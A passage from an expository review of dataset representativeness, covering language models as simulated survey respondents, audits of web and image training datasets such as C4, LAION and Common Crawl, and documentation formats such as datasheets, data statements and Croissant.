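In all these experiments, the researchers knew the source of each example and could retrain without a given source. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models. Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2022 that CLIP and several other leading image models had been trained on private datasets.

The experimental models are also much smaller, and small trials can mislead. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) has "Don't Scale" in its subtitle, referring to experiments on how to mix data sources. One problem is that a small source may have enough text for a short trial, but a full training run has to repeat it many times. Mohri and colleagues, who trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, note that they did not test newer designs or *post-training*, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Either might change how much the original data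 matter.

Laboratory experiments can show that a skewed source is able to cause a certain kind of error, but measuring that error in a deployed model requires testing the model on the people or cases it is meant for.

### Language models as survey respondents

Public opinion is one area where this can be tested. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes AI-simulated focus groups as a new tool for political campaigns, and market researchers use simulated consumers. Anyone who asks a language model what the public thinks treats a vast body of text, mostly from the web, as if it represented people.

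Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured how far models' answers to survey questions were from people's. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, point out that a pollster can't tell from such a distance how many interviews a model could replace. They instead express accuracy as an equivalent number of random respondents, a measure much like Meng's effective sample size but averaged over many questions.

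They asked 16 models to estimate the percentage of people who had chosen each answer to 961 questions from seven large survey programmes.

| Way of estimating the answers | Worth in random respondents |
|---|---|
| Assume that every option is equally popular | 4 |
| Use real answers to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Use another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| The weakest model | 6 |
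| The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 |

On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people typically misses the true percentage by about 10 points. Adding the strongest model's estimate to a survey of 1,000 people would improve its accuracy about as much as surveying 23 more people.

Larger models did better, but combining models hardly helped because they made the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Bang and colleagues think the models probably draw on largely the same public record, and so lack the same information. Taking agreement between models as confirmation would be a mistake much like trusting a biased poll because it has many respondents.

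The models may also have read some of the published results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a much-studied American survey, but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. The higher figures arose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. On surveys in Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

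Other recent comparisons are mostly unfavourable too. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that surveys of "digital twins", simulated people built from profiles, estimated public opinion poorly, especially that of Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) also reported, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that the simulated people exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

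*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a mismatch between simulated and real answers in six models. Survey statisticians would normally try weighting, but weighting the simulated people to match the real survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely changed the results. Weighting cannot help if the model is wrong about what the people in a group think. Better prompts may not help either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompt changes that improve agreement with individual answers can make the overall spread of answers less accurate.

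Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls in 14 US Senate races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, while the averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and 14 races is a small sample, but the result is in the same direction as Pew's.

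The most favourable result comes from market research. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, based on 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulated consumers reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of the human surveys. However, the study compared ratings of hypothetical products and did not check what anyone later bought.

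Models are more useful when they are given real survey answers. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents, and about 50 after Bang and colleagues showed it the results for half of the poll's other questions. Recent results from other polling firms barely helped, so the gain came from answers collected in the same survey. For a subgroup such as one party's voters, the model alone was worth 27 respondents from that group, the poll's overall result alone was worth 15, and the two together were worth 163. Bang and colleagues advise pollsters to keep real interviews for groups that are under-represented online and for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

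## Audits of what machine learning datasets contain

Unlike the researchers who ran these experiments, most developers start from a dataset that someone else made, often with a program that copies web pages, and that nobody has read in full. A *dataset audit* is an examination of a finished dataset's contents or records.

Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, surveyed the criticisms that such work had produced and cited boyd and Crawford to dispute the belief that enormous scale makes data general and objective. Their examples include a language dataset with very few female pronouns and a set of online comments in which those containing words for queer identities were disproportionately labelled "toxic". In ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, auditors found millions of pictures of people under offensive labels. ImageNet's maintainers then removed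 a large part of the dataset in response, so some audits no longer describe the current data.

The survey also describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by following its published procedure. The copy had different properties, mainly because its makers combined the judgements of several labellers differently. A complete record of provenance would include details like this.

### Drawing, labelling and comparing

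Some auditors check a dataset's licences and paperwork. Others study its contents. They select a subset small enough to examine, label each item by place, language, group or source, and compare the result with a target.

Anyone who has a whole dataset can easily sample it at random. Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each crawl, so, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out, an auditor can draw pages with known chances of selection. Neyman's guarantee then applies to the archive, but not to the web. In that study it may not cover the whole archive, because the study counts only pages that yield at least 500 characters of text, which are 58 per cent of the 194.9 billion page captures. Common Crawl's own statistics don't show how well the archive represents the web, because, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes, they describe each crawl without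 modelling what it samples.

Auditors have difficulty labelling web pages by their author's country or dialect because few pages state either. They infer these from the server's location or rely on a program or human readers to estimate them, and any errors in the labels carry over into the audit's results.

The auditor also has to choose a target to compare the dataset with. Suppose that 2 per cent of a dataset's pictures come from India. That is low compared with India's share of the world's population, about 18 per cent, but it may not be low compared with India's share of the pictures on the web, and it is irrelevant to a program that will inspect parts in a Norwegian factory. Chasalow and Levy explain that a sample matching its population in every respect is appealing because people hope to reuse one dataset for any purpose. No such sample exists, so choosing a target means deciding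 whom the dataset should serve.

### Pictures and faces

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, asked whether developers in poorer countries could rely on ImageNet and Open Images, two free collections widely used for training image classifiers. They used web addresses and surrounding text to infer the country of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and of a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million. Of the located Open Images pictures, 60 per cent came from six countries in North America and Europe, including 32 per cent from the United States. China supplied 1 per cent and India 2 per cent. The American share of the located ImageNet pictures was about 45 per cent.

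The pictures with a known country of origin may not be typical of the rest, but this selection problem is probably too small to explain the skew. For India's share of Open Images to match its share of the world's population, more than a fifth of the 7 million pictures of unknown origin would have to be from India.

Shankar and colleagues then tested classifiers that others had trained on each collection. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from a community they identified with, and used location data to gather more pictures from 15 countries. The Open Images classifier recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence and Ethiopian and Pakistani ones much less consistently. The ImageNet classifier tended to label the Hyderabad bridegrooms as chain mail. Results for some other subjects hardly differed between countries. The true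 gaps may be larger, because the search tools that supplied the pictures rely partly on image classifiers and may have missed pictures that are hard to classify.

An audit of wildlife images can compare a dataset with a list of all known species. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) makes this comparison for the birds in ImageNet. About 48 per cent of ImageNet's birds are found in Europe, where only 5 per cent of the world's bird species occur, and 62 per cent of the pictures labelled "jay" show the blue jay, an American bird. A species list can't determine what a dataset should contain, because that depends on how the dataset will be used. A program for European birdwatchers, for example, would probably get worse if every species in the world had an equal share of the pictures.

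Skewed data can cause errors when used for training and hide them when used for testing. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two benchmarks, sets of pictures that developers use to test face-analysis programs. They labelled one photograph of each person using dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2 per cent of the 2,194 they could label in the other, Adience. Women with darker skin were only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A. Getting a third of them wrong would add about one and a half percentage points to a program's overall error rate, which a developer could easily overlook.

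Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The set does not match any country's population, because they wanted it to cover different groups rather than represent them in proportion. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify faces as male or female. Error rates were 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for women with darker skin and at most 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin. The portraits from African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, but the pattern also held within the South African set, where the portraits were clear and consistent. These figures are from April and May 2017 and do not show how current products perform.

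### Whether a larger web dataset is more diverse

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that the size of a web dataset does not guarantee that it reflects the diversity of people's views, because people drop out at every stage of its collection. Some are not online, and others post little or leave sites where other users harass them. Crawlers find pages by following links, so they miss pages that few others link to. Filters then remove more pages. Audits can test each of these stages, though some better than others.

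Who is online is the hardest stage to test, because people who are not online leave nothing to count. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. They looked up the servers behind 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found 51.3 per cent in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many. Server location is weak evidence of who is online, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. It also does not distinguish people without internet access from people who have it but publish nothing.

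Text in a group's language may not come from that group. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training collections for African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. They used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues, which was developed on tweets, then asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. Where the classifier put the probability of African American English between 50 and 60 per cent, the judges found features of it in 44.7 per cent of the texts. Where it put the probability above 90 per cent, they found them in only 23 per cent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

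Even among the C4 texts that did have these features, the judges thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts that imitated the variety. This casts doubt on the 2021 audit's finding that 0.07 per cent of C4's documents were in African American English. If the judges are right, the true share may be less than half that, unless the classifier also missed many genuine texts.

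Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose pages. Since 2017 Common Crawl has relied on *harmonic centrality*, a score for how close a website is to other websites through links. A site scores one point for every site that links to it directly, half a point for every site two links away, a third of a point for every site three links away, and so on. The crawler is more likely to visit a site with a high score and takes more of its pages, though it gives some extra priority to new pages and pages it has not visited for a while. Common Crawl says each crawl contains about three billion pages. Its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023.

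This works much as Bender and colleagues feared, since a small community's new website has few links and so a low score. Baack adds that most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs on American machines and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. Common Crawl's staff reject the popular idea that they hold a copy of the internet, and the director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would take in more junk. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that centrality is a poor way to find good pages. When a crawler could fetch only a tenth of the pages, visiting the most central sites first yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order. A crawler that knew each site's quality in advance would have collected four to eight times as many. Centrality also varies by language, so the ranking partly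 favours some languages over others.

Nobody has a list of the whole web to check a crawl against, but Slovakia publishes a list of its registered web addresses. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 addresses at random from the 493,505 on that list and found 7,787 working sites. Only 2,010 of these appeared in Common Crawl's records for July to September 2026, so about three-quarters were missing. A site can block the crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, but only 2.75 per cent of the missing sites had done so. Such refusals therefore explain very little of the gap in Slovakia.

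Refusals are more common among large sites. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit of three training collections, which found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text and on 3.4 per cent of a random sample of sites. The *New York Times* was a prominent source in C4, but by the time of Baack's study it was blocking Common Crawl from most or all of its pages. Some of the best-known sources are therefore now missing, and the mix that Dodge and colleagues found in a 2019 crawl is no longer a safe guide to what newer crawls contain.

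C4's makers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues recovered the dropped documents and sorted them with a dialect classifier. The word list had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Some of the difference may arise because the classifier tends to pick out song lyrics and pages about rappers, which are likely to contain listed words.

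The list also removed many harmless documents. In a random sample of 100,000 dropped documents, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

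Many developers now filter text with programs that score each document, rather than with word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on web text, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to the English associated with White Americans. The test did not measure how many documents each filter would remove. Most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation higher than song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues concluded that the choice of sources may affect the resulting dataset more than the filters do.

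### Size itself

Deas and colleagues' counts allow a direct comparison of size with diversity. They come from the unreliable classifier, so the differences between collections are more informative than the totals.

| Collection | Documents | Labelled as African American English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama (non-copyrighted parts) | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
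| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |

RefinedWeb and RedPajama are the same size and both consist mostly of pages from Common Crawl, but RefinedWeb has 18 times as many documents labelled as African American English. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that scores as highly educational, is five times as large as C4 but has about an eighteenth as many documents with this label. These comparisons support Bender and colleagues' point that size does not guarantee diversity. Size can still help, since Dolma has about seven times as many documents as C4 and eleven times as many labelled as African American English. Rolf and colleagues found that a model's error on a group can depend on the number of examples from that group, regardless of their share of the dataset.

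A larger collection may also contain a higher proportion of harmful material. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures, with the English part of its successor, which has 2 billion. They sampled 16 million captions across the files of both and used a program to estimate the probabilities that each caption was hateful, aimed at particular people, or aggressive. They counted a caption as harmful if any of these probabilities exceeded one half. The share of harmful captions rose from 0.298 per cent in the smaller set to 0.344 per cent in the larger, an increase of about 15 per cent, or 12 per cent between the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals.

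Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, but the larger size may not be the cause either. LAION had also relaxed its test of whether a caption matches its picture, lowering the required score from 0.3 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the additional pairs came from lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. Their result still weakens the hope that the proportion of bad material falls as a collection grows. It also shows that a smaller collection can be a poor guide to a larger one. Extrapolating from the smaller set gave at most 7.1 million probably hateful captions in the larger, but sampling the larger set itself gave at least 7.9 million. LAION's safety filter missed some of these captions because it checked only the pictures, and 0.24 per cent of the pictures it rated safe had captions that scored as probably hateful.

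### Whether a model should mirror the web

A developer can accept all these findings and still deny that they reveal a fault. A training set only has to produce a good model, and by Rolf and colleagues' formula the best training set often over-represents small groups, so there is no reason to aim for the proportions of the web or the world. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a skewed dataset alone that the model must be bad, but the developer still has to say whom the model is for and whether the data serve them.

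Developers can also change the mix after the crawl. Common Crawl's director told Baack that it is up to the archive's users to decide which pages to remove, because a researcher measuring hate speech needs pages that others would discard. Developers often combine filtered web pages with smaller sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Further training can also alter how the model behaves. Pouget and colleagues' image models kept an advantage from worldwide data after a short period of training on English data.

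Baack doubts that this is enough. Many developers reuse a handful of filtered versions of Common Crawl, and the people who made those versions do not update them in response to criticism. BigScience, a project to build a more open, multilingual alternative to the large companies' models, still included a filtered version of Common Crawl because leaving it out might have made comparisons with earlier models invalid. Filtering also works only on material that somebody has collected, so it cannot recover conversations that nobody put online.

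Including more text from a group may not serve that group either. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in the English associated with White Americans, so a model may need to understand a variety of English without imitating it. Collecting more text without a community's consent also increases the risks to its privacy. Three judges working for Deas and colleagues rated 24.5 per cent of C4's texts in African American English as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because the judges agreed no more often than chance about which texts did so.

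### From the data to the model

An audit of a dataset's contents does not measure how they affect a model. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4 tended to connect "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". They said they had not shown that the text caused the model's bias. That would require changing the text and retraining the model.

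Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers but did not retrain them on data from a more balanced mix of countries. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors in commercial programs whose makers did not disclose their training data. They suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data, but they could not check this. In training experiments by Alloula and colleagues, changing a group's share of the data sometimes made no difference, which is a reason not to assume that a model works badly for a group missing from its data.

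Researchers could trace gender and racial biases in early language software to its training text, but the size and secrecy of newer datasets make this harder, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025). Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3, and Baack reports that leading companies cite competition as their reason for disclosing nothing. ImageNet, C4 and LAION received so much scrutiny because their makers published them. Auditors therefore work with a selected sample of datasets, and the faults they find may be more or less common in the ones companies keep private.

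## From the 2012 argument to the datasheet

An auditor who starts from a finished dataset cannot recover some facts about how it was made, though its makers knew many of them at the time. In March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and five colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that makers should record these facts in a document called a *datasheet* and release it with the data. A much revised version of the paper appeared in December 2021.

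Kate Crawford co-wrote *Datasheets for Datasets* with six others in 2018, six years after she wrote *Critical Questions for Big Data* with danah boyd. Most of the datasheet's content matches the earlier argument, but there is less evidence that one led to the other than Crawford's role in both papers suggests.

### The model from electronics

Manufacturers of electronic parts issue a datasheet with every product, however simple or complex. The 2018 draft reprints one for a small aluminium capacitor, which works between −40°C and 85°C and whose capacitance may be up to 20 per cent above or below the rated value. An engineer can use such figures to judge whether the part suits a particular device. Gebru and colleagues wanted a three-to-five-page document that would let someone judge whether a dataset suits a particular use.

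They also considered why manufacturers write datasheets. No engineer would buy a part without one, and a seller who fails to rule out a dangerous use may be liable if the part fails in that use. Neither pressure applied to datasets in 2018. Developers trained programs on datasets whose limits they did not know, and a program's failure was hard to trace back to its data.

The comparison has a limit that the draft does not discuss. A dataset has no single tolerance like a capacitor's 20 per cent, because its data defect correlation changes with the variable under study. A datasheet for a dataset therefore consists mostly of prose about the data's history, and the reader has to work out what that history means for a particular purpose.

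Gebru and colleagues looked at the car industry as well as electronics. American safety rules required crash-test dummies from 1973, but nearly all had male proportions, and frontal crash tests did not have to include a female dummy until 2011. A study of cars made between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47 per cent more likely than men to suffer serious injury in similar crashes. The draft calls this a "bad dataset" problem. Face benchmarks with few darker-skinned women had a similar problem, since in both cases a skewed test could hide a fault.

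### Two years of revision

The team first tried their questions on two well-known datasets, one of film reviews and the other Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has 13,233 photographs of faces from online news. They chose these largely because the makers had documented them unusually well. Even so, in the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the answer is "Unknown" for who collected the photographs, when they did so, and whether any information is missing. Other researchers later found that 77.5 per cent of the people in the dataset were male, 83.5 per cent were White, and under 2 per cent were aged 20 or younger.

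Over about two years the team then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, and collected comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers. They reworded questions that invited only a yes or no. Product teams were more likely to answer the legal and ethical questions when these were spread through the form than when they were grouped in their own section, as in the draft. The draft had also asked makers whether their dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. After lawyers reviewed the questions, the team replaced those of this kind with factual ones relevant to compliance, so that nobody has to make a legal judgement to fill in the form.

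### The 57 questions beside the 2012 text

The published version has 57 questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation (4 questions), composition (16), collection process (12), preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (4), uses (6), distribution (7) and maintenance (8). Each group ends with "Any other comments?", which leaves 50 substantive questions. Makers are meant to read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, while they can still change their plans, and to answer them afterwards.

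Two of the questions correspond to boyd and Crawford's point that researchers must know where their data come from. Under question 7, the maker states whether the dataset contains every possible instance (one item, such as a photograph or a tweet) or is "a sample (not necessarily random)" from a larger set. If it is a sample, the maker names the larger set, says whether the sample represents it, and describes any checks. Question 23 covers the sampling strategy, including the selection probabilities if it was random. Full answers to both would supply the information that Neyman thought a statistician needed and that boyd and Crawford could not find out about Twitter.

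These questions changed between the draft and the published version. In the draft, the maker had to name the "population" behind the sample and explain how any lack of representativeness affected possible uses. The published version replaces "population" with "larger set" and adds the request for evidence. The new wording matters because the larger set need not be the population that a later claim is about. A maker could truthfully report that a collection of tweets represents all public tweets, but a reader interested in public opinion would learn nothing from that about how well tweets represent the public.

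Questions 40 and 41 have to deal with that gap. They cover anything about the data or its collection that might affect future uses, and tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. They come closest to the 2012 demand that researchers account for the limits on the questions they can ask. The draft included another question of this kind, since dropped from the published list, on whether the collection procedure had achieved the dataset's purpose and, if not, what the limitations were.

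Other parts of the 2012 article also have counterparts:

- Its warnings about gaps and losses correspond to question 10, on missing information, and question 13, on errors, noise and redundancies.
- boyd and Crawford argued that cleaning data is already interpretation. Questions 33 to 35 cover what cleaning the makers did, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software.
- Context appears in question 21, which separates data that someone observed directly from data that people reported about themselves. That would distinguish the weight on a dating profile from the weight on a clinic's chart. Question 25 covers the dates of collection, and whether the material itself is older, as when someone gathers old news articles.
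- The provocation that accessible data are not automatically ethical to use corresponds to questions 26 to 31, on ethical review, notice, consent and the chance to withdraw it.

Datasheets leave out some of the 2012 argument. boyd and Crawford argued that a researcher's identity and perspective shape the analysis. A datasheet records who made and paid for a dataset but does not cover how their outlook affected it. It also has no question about apophenia, which is reasonable, since people find false patterns when they analyse data, not when they collect it. Datasheets only partly address unequal access. They do not open closed datasets, though the published version suggests that people without access could use the description to build a similar one.

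### A datasheet for a collection of tweets

Suppose that in 2012 a researcher saved everything from Twitter's 1 per cent feed for a month and wanted to share the collection along with a datasheet. The researcher would know only the dates of collection and what boyd and Crawford had reported about the feed.

| Question | What the researcher could write | What would have to be "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
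| 7. Is it a sample, and of what? | A sample of roughly 1 per cent of public tweets | Nothing |
| 7. Does it represent the larger set, and how did anyone check? | It does not represent all tweets, because protected accounts are missing | Whether it represents public tweets, and how to check |
| 13. Errors, noise and redundancies | Bots post some tweets, and some people post from several accounts | How many tweets come from bots, and which ones Twitter removed or lost |
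| 17. Groups of people in the data | The authors are Twitter users, who are not typical of the world's population | Their ages, genders and countries |
| 23. Sampling strategy | Nothing | The whole answer |
| 25. Dates | The first and last days of collection, from the log | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| 40. Features that might affect later uses | Accounts are not people, and 40 per cent of active users only read | How far this would distort a particular result |
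| 41. Uses to avoid | Measuring what the public thinks, or counting people by counting accounts | Whether it is safe even to count topics on Twitter |

The researcher can say a good deal about how Twitter users differ from the public, but anyone could learn this from the 2012 article without seeing the tweets. The most serious omission is the answer to question 23, which asks for the sampling strategy. Without it, nobody can tell whether a million of these tweets are as informative as a random sample of a million or of far fewer.

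Writing "unknown" there still warns later users not to quote a margin of error as if Twitter had drawn the tweets at random, which a file with no documentation would not do. The published version therefore recommends that makers answer as many questions as they can rather than abandon the datasheet because some answers are missing.

Six years after boyd and Crawford raised the problem, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter worked out from outside Twitter how the company chose the tweets, which in effect answered question 23.

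### Evidence of influence

Crawford, who co-wrote both papers, is the clearest link between them. Both boyd and Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research in 2012, and five of the 2018 draft's seven authors listed it as an affiliation. The draft's complaint that many datasets come with little or no account of "how representative the dataset is of a particular population" would fit in the earlier article.

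But the draft has 55 references and the published version 26, and neither list includes *Critical Questions for Big Data*. The published version names electronics as its model. It also mentions research on provenance in databases, which traces how an entry came to be there, and notes that people in machine learning rarely discuss provenance. Failures of machine learning prompted the paper most directly, including those found in Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of face-analysis programs and in studies of gender and racial bias in language software.

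Other documentation formats have similar histories. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) lists seven, which research groups and companies began developing around 2017 and 2018 in response to harms from AI. It traces each to a model such as food labels, a supplier's declaration that a product meets a standard, or the reporting rules of medical research. Neither the guide nor the 2018 paper that introduced data statements cites boyd and Crawford. Research data management, a branch of information science, had been documenting datasets for much longer but also seems to have had little influence. *What is a Data Document* (2025) notes few points of contact between that field and the AI work.

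The similar content is weak evidence that the documentation formats derive from boyd and Crawford's article, because the idea was already old in 2012. Kiær asked in 1897 that every partial survey document how its sample was made up, and boyd and Crawford themselves presented such care as a long-standing habit of social scientists. The designers of several formats could have picked up the habit elsewhere. Some critics of machine learning datasets did build on the article directly, since Paullada and colleagues cite it in their survey. Crawford may well have brought the concern to the datasheet. But neither version of the datasheet paper credits the article, and researchers trying to explain why face-analysis programs failed on darker-skinned women would probably have asked about samples without it.

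boyd and Crawford left the work of investigating a dataset mainly to the analyst, whereas with a datasheet, the makers describe the data once for every later analyst. This is an improvement because the makers are more likely to know the answers and analysts no longer have to investigate the same dataset separately. The datasheet approach fails when the makers built their dataset from somebody else's, as the researcher with the tweets did, unless the original owner also wrote a datasheet.

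It also leaves the analyst to judge whether the data suit the target population of a new claim. Makers cannot do this because only the analyst knows which population that is. The published version concedes that makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset. An analyst who treats a complete datasheet as proof that the data are suitable skips this judgment, which was the part of the duty that mattered most to boyd and Crawford.

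### Data statements for language

Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions for any kind of data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a record specifically for text and speech. Such a record was needed because, in surveys of two language technology conferences, between 33 and 81 per cent of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

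A *data statement* explains why the dataset's makers chose its texts and describes the variety of language precisely, for instance English as spoken in Palo Alto, California. It also covers the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position, the occasion on which they spoke or wrote, and the topic and type of text. It gives similar details about the annotators, the people who labelled the data. The data statement therefore includes some of the 2012 argument that the datasheet leaves out, because Bender and Friedman hold that annotators' backgrounds affect how they perceive the language they label.

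One of their examples is another collection of tweets, about 19,000 of them, labelled for hate speech. The makers had searched Twitter for contentious terms, some of which came from feminist Facebook groups, and had added tweets by people who used those terms often. About 23 per cent of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking programme, *My Kitchen Rules*. Of the 16 expert annotators, 13 were women, and nearly all were native speakers of Danish. Nobody had asked the people who wrote the tweets about themselves, so the statement records their gender and social position as missing.

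A developer who had read the statement would expect a program trained on such a file to learn a good deal about arguments over a television show, and might check whether it recognises sexism in other contexts. Without it, the developer could easily take the file for a general sample of online abuse.

Bender and Friedman also left part of the duty to the analyst. In their proposal, the dataset's makers write a full statement, and everyone who later trains or tests a system on the data includes a summary of 60 to 100 words in their own paper, with a pointer to the full version. Bender and Friedman admit that this may seem repetitive for a well-known dataset, but it is meant to make each author reconsider whether the data suit the new purpose, which is close to what boyd and Crawford wanted.

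McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman revised the format after comparing it with datasheets and holding a workshop with people who work on language technology. The revised version, set out in a 2021 guide, has 15 elements, seven of them new. One new element, on limitations, covers anything that might hinder the collection of "a fully representative dataset", and the makers should ideally think about it before they start. Another covers filtering and other processing, the stage at which C4's list of "bad" words did so much damage.

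The guide tells dataset makers to state what they do not know. If they have no information about the speakers, it recommends an estimate from studies of the wider group, such as surveys of Wikipedia's editors, instead of guesses based on people's names. This avoids the errors of guessing from names but brings back the earlier problem of representativeness, because the people whose text is in the dataset may not resemble the average editor.

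### Shorter and machine-readable formats

Most datasheets and data statements are long, and Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major describe the datasheet as a document for experts. The Dataset Nutrition Label, which a group at the MIT Media Lab announced in 2018, borrows from the labels on packaged food. It describes a dataset's construction and contents in a short, standard layout that non-experts can also follow. Its makers later added some of the datasheet's questions.

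Google researchers presented Data Cards in 2022 to accompany longer documents such as datasheets. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models online, was already using the name for its own format. Google's version includes methods for adapting the card to different datasets and organisations, so that people in different jobs can contribute to it and understand it. Teams that wrote the cards noticed things about their own data, such as a high share of "unknown" values that needed an explanation.

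A person has to read each of these documents, and Hugging Face alone hosts more than 500,000 public datasets. The Croissant format gives each fact a named field that software can read, so a program can search thousands of datasets by licence or language. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1, the format as it stood in October 2026. Ten are core fields such as the name, creator and licence. The other twenty are "responsible AI" fields, which cover things such as how and when the data was collected, missing data, processing, intended uses and limitations. The hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format, and in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires the responsible-AI fields with every submitted dataset.

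A hosting site can fill in some of the fields automatically by inspecting the files, but not the ones that matter most to boyd and Crawford's argument, because the files do not show why someone collected the data or whom they missed. That information has to come from the makers, who often have not published it. Arda and colleagues looked for the 30 fields in 602 papers that introduce datasets. More than 99 per cent gave a name, description and creator, and more than 90 per cent discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or described missing data, which correspond roughly to the datasheet's questions 25 and 10. These rates are approximate, because people checked the fields for only 102 papers and an AI model read the rest.

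People can also interpret the same fixed field differently. At least three people checked the "publisher" field for each of the 102 papers, and they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Some took the publisher to be the site that hosts the data, some the journal or conference, and some the institution where the makers worked. The description of how the makers collected the data is free text. A program can find every dataset that has one, but a person still has to judge whether it would let a reader work out who is missing from the data.

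## Studies of whether documentation gets written and whether it helps

Researchers have watched engineers work with datasheets, asked other people to write them, counted the documentation records on public sites, and checked some entries against the original sources. These methods show whether people write and read documentation and whether it is accurate. None of the studies measured whether models built from documented data work better.

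### Whether a datasheet helps its reader

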